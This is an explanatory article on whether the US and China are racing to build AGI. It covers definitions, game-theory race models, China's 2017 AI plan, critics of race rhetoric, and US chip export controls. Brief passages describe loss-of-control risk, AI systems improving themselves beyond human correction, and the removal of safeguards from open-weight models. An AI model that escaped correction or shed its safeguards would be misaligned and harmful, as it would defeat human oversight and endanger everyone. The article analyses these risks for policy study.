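# The US–China Race to AGI: The Framing, Its Critics, and China's Focus on Applications

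## What a race to AGI would mean

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many American officials and company heads say the two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is, roughly, AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Critics answer that China's government has mostly wanted AI that is useful in factories, hospitals and offices, and that talk of a race could create the danger it describes. A good deal of policy depends on who is right. Ryan Hass, China director at Brookings, a Washington research institute, said in its podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that the Trump administration often invokes the race to explain its push for more energy production and lighter regulation of AI companies.

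### The vocabulary

People who use the term AGI disagree about what a system must be able to do to qualify. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's DeepMind laboratory, requires more or less every cognitive task that a person can do. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they measure with the kinds of test that psychologists developed for people. They found the systems of 2025 narrower than such an adult overall, though far better at some tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) names long-term memory as one of the gaps. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults Hassabis's definition for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. A definition that covers only mental work excludes robotics, one of China's strongest fields. Kyle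 Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, expects robotics and self-driving vehicles to advance faster in China than in the United States.

People might also not notice when a country had won the race. R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on cyber diplomacy in the Obama administration, told Brookings in June 2026 that one could argue a form of AGI already exists, and that there will be no announcement on the day it arrives.

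Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but at the end of September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the definition of AI in American law, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. That definition would include a spam filter. So an American official who said in late 2026 that the country must lead in SI was not necessarily talking about AGI.

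A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. Developers train it on very large amounts of data by adjusting its weights, the strengths of the connections inside it. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

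A frontier model is one of the most capable general models in existence at a given time. Lawmakers have tried to define such models by the number of calculations used to train them. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in an American order of 2023. Under an order of June 2026, American agencies are to use a secret benchmark instead, which the National Security Agency will apply, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes the frontier, which is relative to other models, from AGI, which is relative to people. Talk of a race can obscure this distinction. Some developer always leads at the frontier, but it may not be close to AGI or even heading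 for it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe. Publishing the weights makes the model cheap to use. It also makes the model hard to control, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

### The actors

In the United States, the government sets rules and export limits, but private companies build and pay for the models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Nvidia designs most of the chips. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), they agreed to develop frontier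 systems safely while preserving America's technological advantage. "We can win safely," said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

China's government, under the Communist Party and its leader Xi Jinping, writes national plans for AI and works closely with the companies that carry them out. Six companies matter most in what follows:

- DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and names its models after itself
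- Alibaba, the online retailer, which develops the Qwen models
- Zhipu, a university spin-off that now trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models
- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, which makes Kimi
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, which makes Doubao
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, which makes Hunyuan

Edelman thinks it highly likely that Nvidia, Apple, Google and perhaps Amazon together generate more free cash than the Chinese party-state can direct at AI, though he invited others to check his calculations.

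### Three things that "AI race" can mean

Sometimes the phrase describes commercial rivalry, in which companies compete for customers, talent and investment, both within countries and across borders. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3, Chan (2026) discusses the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic alongside what he calls an arguably bigger one between the two countries. Business rivals also buy from each other. Chan told Brookings that many American developers like Chinese open models and many Chinese developers like Claude. Several firms can do well in such a market at once.

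At other times, "race" refers to a military build-up in which each country adds AI to its weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations to keep up with the other. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum meant something like this, or at least borrowed its language, when he said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Such a build-up doesn't require AGI, because even an air-defence system that uses ordinary, unreliable AI is enough to worry a neighbour.

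A race to AGI is different because it has a finish line, even if a vague one, and a prize for whoever crosses it first.

Officials seldom make clear which of these they mean. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in science, places the country in a race for "global technology dominance" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, 2025). The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with the claim that the United States continues to lead the world in AI. A country could dominate or lead in sales, chips, weapons or everyday use, so such statements are not by themselves evidence of a race to AGI.

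### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, each state builds up military power in response to the other's build-up. Each tries to stay ahead, or at least level, and the competition can go on for decades because there is no finishing line.

Two states that both prefer peace can still end up in a race. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave what became the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, and much of what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. A British navy strong enough to protect British shipping could also raid other countries' coasts, even if Britain intended it only for defense.

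Jervis explains the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag, which is everyone's first choice, but a single hunter who chases a rabbit spoils the hunt for the rest. A hunter who doubts the others therefore chases the rabbit too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, so in a single round both cheat. Much of the AI dispute depends on which game the two governments are playing. If each most wants neither side to rush, reassurance and inspection may be enough. If each would rather win alone, an agreement needs penalties or a long future of repeated dealings to last.

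Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author considered three cases (only Britain builds, only Russia builds, both build) but not the case in which neither builds, and concluded that Britain should build.

The strength of the dilemma depends heavily on how much a state stands to lose by coming second. American officials and scientists disagreed about this when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

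MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares two models of how such rivalries go wrong. In the spiral model, fear drives both sides. One state threatens or punishes the other to make it behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and grows more hostile. The first then concludes that it was too mild and increases the pressure. In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. One state makes concessions to calm the other, which infers that threats work, demands more, and may ignore a later warning that is meant seriously. The spiral model calls for conciliation and the deterrence model for firmness, and either remedy makes matters worse if leaders apply it to the wrong rival. Jervis's example of misplaced conciliation is British policy towards Hitler, which treated an aggressor as an insecure state with reasonable grievances.

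According to the MIT notes, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong or when they would help it take more. Advanced chips look like that kind of concession, since whoever owns them can use them to train stronger models. But if China mainly wants AI for its economy and fears being cut off, the spiral model fits better, and each new restriction adds to that fear.

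Specialists define these terms slightly differently. A second set of MIT notes reserves "spiral" for conflicts that rest on misperception, and separates these from conflicts that arise from security competition itself. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* instead treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. The distinction matters because better information can end a misunderstanding, but two states that understand each other perfectly may still have reason to be afraid.

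### Four conditions for a race to AGI

The United States and China would be in a race to AGI only if both sought the same goal, both were trying to reach it first, each sped up because of the other, and reaching it first brought a lasting advantage.

In a race to AGI, both sides must be pursuing AGI, not simply better AI. Chan thinks China's leaders take AI very seriously but don't share the American laboratories' fixation on AGI, although some Chinese founders do talk about it. Whether both sides have the same goal therefore depends on whether a "side" is a government or its companies, because neither a Chinese founder's ambition nor OpenAI's charter is government policy.

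A country may also want AGI but be content to get it second. Following costs less than leading, particularly if the leader's methods leak or its models can be copied. If a country puts scarce compute into the largest training runs even though other uses would earn more, that is evidence that it is trying to be first.

The causal condition is the hardest to check. Chan cites estimates of a trillion dollars or more for American data centres and computing in 2027, but he attributes the spending to a race among American laboratories, which might well spend as much if China had no AI industry. Edelman sees the race as more of an after-the-fact justification in the United States, and as more deeply built into politics and economics in China. He also wonders whether American restrictions strengthened the Chinese nationalists who wanted a domestic chip industry. That would be a reaction to the United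 States, but seeking self-sufficiency in chips is not the same as seeking AGI. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin, in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, flatly rejects the belief that China will continue if America slows down.

The prize in such a race is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The argument that AGI would give the winner this advantage often rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. A lead of months might then widen until nobody could close it. The hydrogen bomb is a reason for caution, because the American lead lasted about three years. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

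These four conditions can hold or fail separately. If the prize is real but only one country wants it, there is no race, and the arguments for haste lose much of their force. If the prize is an illusion but both governments believe in it, they may still race and take all the same risks for no gain. The actions of the two governments and their companies, up to the talks of late 2026, have to be compared with all four conditions.

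### The risks at stake

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Competition can raise this risk because checking a system takes time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

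War could start by accident. Edelman gives the example of a crisis in which an aircraft is downed or an AI-enabled air-defence system misfires, nobody can explain what happened, and there is little time to talk. A government could also start a war deliberately. Jervis argued that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to strike early, and a government that believed its rival was months away from a decisive advantage might reason the same way.

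Misuse means people using AI to cause harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. The safety report describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. Open-weight models make misuse harder to prevent and trace, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

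The fourth danger is domination by one power, which could use a decisive lead in AI to impose its will on every other country. European governments already worry about milder forms of dependence. Edelman reports that they fear Washington might one day cut their companies off from American models. Measures against one of these dangers can make another worse. If a country slows down to keep its own systems under control and its rival does not, the rival becomes more likely to dominate. Open weights reduce any single power's control but also give criminals the same abilities.

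## 2013 to 2019: the first race models and the first objections

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how competition could make AI more dangerous by changing how developers behave. They assumed that precautions slow a developer down and that the first to succeed gains a great advantage, then calculated how much care each competitor would take. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The paper does not mention the United States or China, and its competing "teams" could be companies or governments.

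### A race between teams

Each team has a capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, describes c as how quickly a team could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely is the winner's s, whatever precautions the other teams took. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.

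A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. The model leaves out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach this equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions a little because the others have reduced theirs.

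Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower on average. The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about that much. The follower stays behind as long as

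(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be and still win. It therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with Δ in place of D. For a lead of 0.2 it yields:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Value to the follower of staying behind | Value to the follower of overtaking |
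|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so the follower never does. When enmity is highest, the possibility of being overtaken is enough to make the leader accept an 80% chance of disaster, even though its lead is no smaller than in the row where it takes no risk.

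### More teams, less enmity, more information

In the full model the lead varies. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, a team can beat a more capable rival by being slightly more reckless, and as µ approaches zero nobody takes any precautions. When µ is large, recklessness gains little. With µ = 2, so that capabilities vary twice as widely as safety levels can, the paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

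| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk, while adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

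In the model, total ignorance is never more dangerous than having information, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that can't tell where it stands has to choose one level of care for every situation, whereas a leader that sees a rival close behind knows it must cut corners. Private knowledge is usually safer than public knowledge, though not when µ and enmity are both low. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to total ignorance, since organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish their scores on shared tests, which moves them some way towards public knowledge, usually the most dangerous case.

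The paper's practical advice is to build trust between nations and groups, share discoveries, merge projects and agree on common aims.

### The assumptions behind the results

The large prize for coming first is an assumption of the model, so the model is not evidence that such a prize exists. Enmity, e, also measures more than hostility. Since 1 − e is the value a government places on a rival's success, e is high for a government that hates its rival, but also for one that expects to lose a lot by coming second. A government that expected to live comfortably with a rival's AGI would have a low e, however much it disliked the rival.

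In the model, precautions only slow a team down. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the web forum LessWrong, objected that developers may need to take some precautions for their AI to work at all. If so, even a ruthless team would take some care, and the model overstates the danger.

It also matters who suffers in a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which careful developers give up some of their gains and move more slowly, while careless ones risk a disaster that harms only themselves. This assumption fits a faulty product, which mostly hurts the company that sold it. But an AI system that escaped control could harm everyone, as Armstrong and colleagues assume.

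The largest simplification in the 2013 model may be that each team chooses only once, so it can't make its restraint depend on a rival's or punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms set their speed at every moment, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can settle into either racing or holding back. Greater danger and faster progress in safety both favour holding back. Secrecy also has a different effect once firms can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, presumably because a firm can't reward or punish what it can't see. The 2013 finding is therefore a poor argument for secrecy between governments that hope to reach an agreement.

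### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that originated in China more than 2,500 years ago. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked best in the world, three games to none. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of that match, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). Less than two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a national plan for AI.

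Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into the space race in 1957. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI gave the comparison some support when they told the *New York Times* that the defeats had influenced the plan, according to Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI*. But in May 2016, a year before Ke Jie lost, the government had already issued a three-year programme for using AI across industry (translated in CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*), which carried out a policy from 2015. AlphaGo probably made AI more urgent for Chinese officials, who already knew about it.

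The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, of which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is the standard English version, set targets for three dates:

| Year | Standing in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries overall | More than 150 billion | More than 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | More than 400 billion | More than 5 trillion |
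| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications all at a world-leading level; China is the "primary AI innovation center" | More than 1 trillion | More than 10 trillion |

All the sums measure the size of an industry. No target mentions AGI, and an official could not use the table to judge whether a machine could think as well as a person.

Much of the document concerns applications. Two of its six main tasks are to build a "smart economy" and an "intelligent society", which cover farms, factories, logistics, banks, schools, hospitals, elderly care, courts, traffic and pollution. Under the plan, AI would also predict threats to public order and monitor the public's "psychological changes". The other four tasks cover research and talent, cooperation between civilian and military developers, infrastructure, and large scientific projects.

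The plan also goes beyond applications. It calls AI a new focus of international competition and sets the goal of gaining a "first-mover advantage". Its research agenda includes brain-inspired computing and combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". It also admits that China lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan can be read as a bid for technological supremacy or as a programme of economic modernisation.

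Most of the plan's translators leaned towards the second reading. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers contrasted the plan with the American moon programme, which had one clear goal. He thought the Chinese plan looked more like a wish list, with some passages included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy, and that its drafters cared most about domestic problems, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan as a science ministry's attempt to stay relevant while private companies did the important work. Elsa Kania, who wrote the final part, gave more weight to rivalry. She argued that China's leaders saw innovation in AI as central to international competition, and that the armed forces would try to turn civilian advances into new ways of fighting.

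### How Washington heard it

John Kerry, secretary of state under Obama, later said that China might have been wiser to pursue its goal without announcing it, because the announcement "was heard in Washington and elsewhere" (NZ Herald). Two weeks after the plan appeared, an article listed on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was already describing AlphaGo as a possible second Sputnik (CNAS, 2017).

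American companies and officials soon began using competition with China to support their own aims. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the idea in the AI policy publication Transformer, begins with the 2017 plan. In a sponsored article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared competition in AI to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

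One episode did involve AGI. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's public plan from that year contains nothing like such a project, although a secret one would be unlikely to appear there.

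Transformer's article draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the earliest critics of race talk, so it is not a neutral account. It does show that people with something to gain repeated the claim. Their interest is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false, and the Chinese government had published its ambition to lead.

### Kai-Fu Lee's case for implementation

Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) offered a different account of how China might win. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had made AI good enough for practical use, and Lee expected the gains to come from applying it. He thought this was China's best chance to catch up with the United States and perhaps overtake it. Chinese investors, entrepreneurs and officials could move very fast once they all concentrated on one industry. In 2017, Chinese start-ups received 48%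 of the world's venture funding for AI, more than American ones.

As an investor in Beijing, Lee had a financial interest in this conclusion. A year of high investment is also better evidence of enthusiasm than of results. His argument is strongest if no breakthrough as large as deep learning is coming, because a new one would give the advantage back to whoever made it. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, later proved to be such a breakthrough, and American companies led their development.

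Even so, Lee had described a competition with no fixed end point. A country could win it through better hospitals and factories without ever building AGI. He worried most about mass unemployment, which would affect the winning side too.

### The first critics

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered whether talking about an AI race could itself cause harm. They finished the paper in November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh knew the 2013 model well from discussing it with its creators, who thank him in their paper. He and Cave accepted that talk of a race reflected real changes, including fierce competition for researchers and the ambitions of states such as China.

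"An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018) separates the dangers of talking about a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. Talk of a race can spread fear and discourage cooperation even if nobody is racing. A real race adds pressure to cut corners on safety and governance, and makes conflict more likely. Victory would give one group enormous power over everyone else, even if its AI worked perfectly.

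The formula D/e shows how the first danger could lead to the second. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is also 0.2, so the leader chooses complete safety. If speeches and headlines then persuade both sides that a rival's success would be a calamity, and enmity rises to 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%, even though the technology hasn't changed. The model doesn't show whether speeches can change governments' preferences that much.

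Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). He noted that Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leader in AI would rule the world had become a common view. Scharre thought the greater danger was that belief in a race would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe systems. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, he dismissed fears of a robot uprising and expected the harm to come from people.

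Other critics objected to the term "arms race" itself. Heather Roff, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, said it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre quotes her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), where he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Countries may well race to adopt such a technology, but they would be putting it to use throughout their economies, not only in weapons. The stakes of such a race can be high. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900, when industrialised Europe had 62%.

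Scharre also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race by abnormally fast growth in the military spending of rival states. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. That was too little to drive an arms race in Wallace's sense, but the estimate doesn't show how fast AI spending was growing. By Transformer's figures, which must count AI more narrowly, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 30% a year.

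### The reply that military rivalry was already real

Some analysts who disliked the slogan still thought the rivalry behind it was serious. In *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018), Kania wrote that the United States, China and Russia were clearly competing over military uses of AI and robotics, with the United States in front. The Pentagon had made AI crucial to its strategy for staying ahead of other powers, had begun using algorithms against the Islamic State through Project Maven, and was planning a joint AI centre. China's 2017 plan openly called for AI to support military command and equipment. EFF, an American digital-rights group, also noted in 2018 how quickly armed forces had become interested in machine learning.

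Scharre doesn't dispute any of this, but he prefers to call it a security dilemma and thinks it could go badly even without a surge in spending. If one army lets machines make decisions because they are faster, its rivals may have to do the same, until battles move too quickly for people to control. Automated trading has caused a similar problem in financial markets, but regulators there can halt trading when prices move too fast, and nobody can do that in a war.

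His best example of haste is the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under pressure to keep to a schedule, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect then caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor. Rivalry is therefore only one cause of corner-cutting, and ending the US–China race would not remove the others.

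The choice of words still matters because a government that believes it is losing an arms race will want to spend more and move faster. By 2019 the idea had reached presidential politics. The Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that the United States might be losing the AI arms race to China, and pointed to China's data and research spending. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, answered that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Scharre recommends more testing of military AI, more openness about how each side tests it, and agreements to avoid the worst accidents.

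None of this made the rivalry of the 2010s a race to AGI. In slides on the site of the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit that works on AI risk, Ó hÉigeartaigh described many separate competitions with changing leaders and called AGI a speculative prospect. He added that if AGI came to seem imminent, people might believe that only one side could win and that the first to get there could become impossible to catch. That belief could start a different kind of race, whether or not it was correct.

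## 2021 to 2024: AGI enters American policy towards China

In 2021 the American government treated AI as one of several technologies in which it wanted to stay ahead of China. By the end of 2024, a commission that advises Congress was calling for a crash programme to build AGI first. The biggest practical step in between was a near-ban on selling China the best AI chips, imposed a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were talking about AGI.

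### From a fixed lead to the largest possible lead

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's 2021 *Final Report* presents a strategy for "winning the artificial intelligence era". Its recommendations suit a long competition with no fixed end. According to Transformer, the commissioners asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

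In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave up that kind of target. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a fixed lead, which a country can keep by improving its own products, the largest possible lead also requires slowing the rival down.

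Sullivan's model was the restrictions placed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. He said they had forced the Russians to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. He did not mention AGI. His speech included AI among several computing technologies, and discussed these alongside biotechnology and clean energy.

Sullivan later preferred the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. *As Large of a Lead as Possible* (Klumpp and Hensing, 2024) argues that his earlier phrase, which the paper uses as its title, describes the policy better.

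### What the chip controls covered

The Commerce Department issued the new rules on 7 October 2022, three weeks after the speech. They applied to China as a whole, whereas earlier restrictions had targeted particular firms, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts.

Sellers needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse, for any chip that met both of two thresholds. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992. The second threshold was a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second between chips. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips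 that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia kept the A100's processor, slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the newer H100. In October 2023 the department closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Chips now required a licence if they scored at least 4,800, or if they scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have built a powerful system from many small, efficient chips. Sellers had to notify the government before selling chips in a middle band. One boundary of that band was a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

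| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China under the 2022 rules | Sales to China under the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Licence needed |
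| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

The rules also aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. Sellers needed a licence to supply equipment to Chinese factories that produced any of the following:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at the 14- or 16-nanometre level or below
- working-memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- storage chips (NAND) with 128 layers or more

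American citizens and residents needed permission to help those factories, so engineers who serviced the machines had to leave. The chip limits also covered chips made in foreign factories with American technology. Otherwise the limits would have achieved little, since Taiwan makes most of the chips. The 2023 revision added more machines, including some used to print circuits, and extended the chip limits to more than 40 other countries, through which Chinese buyers might have obtained the chips.

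### Why compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can move. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that officials can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) reports that the American firms Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

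Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, makes a similar case in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The United States and its allies, notably Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, control the supply chain, and he asks how long they can keep that advantage before China makes the equipment itself. He wants the controls to cover components and servicing too.

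Klumpp and Hensing conclude that Biden's measures extended the American lead, at very high cost. The measures also gave China a stronger reason to build its own industry. In March 2023 China's State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission accepts that the controls spurred Chinese chipmakers to develop faster. It puts state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors at more than $150 billion since 2014, not counting a new fund that raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. The controls can explain only part of this spending, which began eight years before them.

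### The military reason and the AGI reason

The Commerce Department justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds. It argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), make military decisions faster and more accurate, and monitor its own population.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke later wrote in The Wire China that a wish to secure an AGI lead over China was reportedly another reason for the controls. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a small group who had overlapped at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, and in the White House science office. The group included Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny. Matheny had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2013 race model, though that paper's practical advice was roughly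 the opposite of export controls.

The dates suggest that AGI was not the main reason for the controls in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and even Transformer places the spread of AGI worries among Biden's senior officials after that. In mid-2025, Sullivan said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the original purpose was to avoid handing a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. Generative AI then "made us think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", he said. He was defending his own record, but his order of events fits the dates. Most likely, the controls began as a military policy that some of its designers already connected with AGI, and more of their colleagues made that connection from 2023.

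The two purposes are hard to separate in practice. Sullivan pointed out that the same chips are used in weapons and hospitals, and that China's policy of "civil-military fusion" ties its technology companies to its armed forces. He saw no way to enforce a promise to use the chips for only one purpose.

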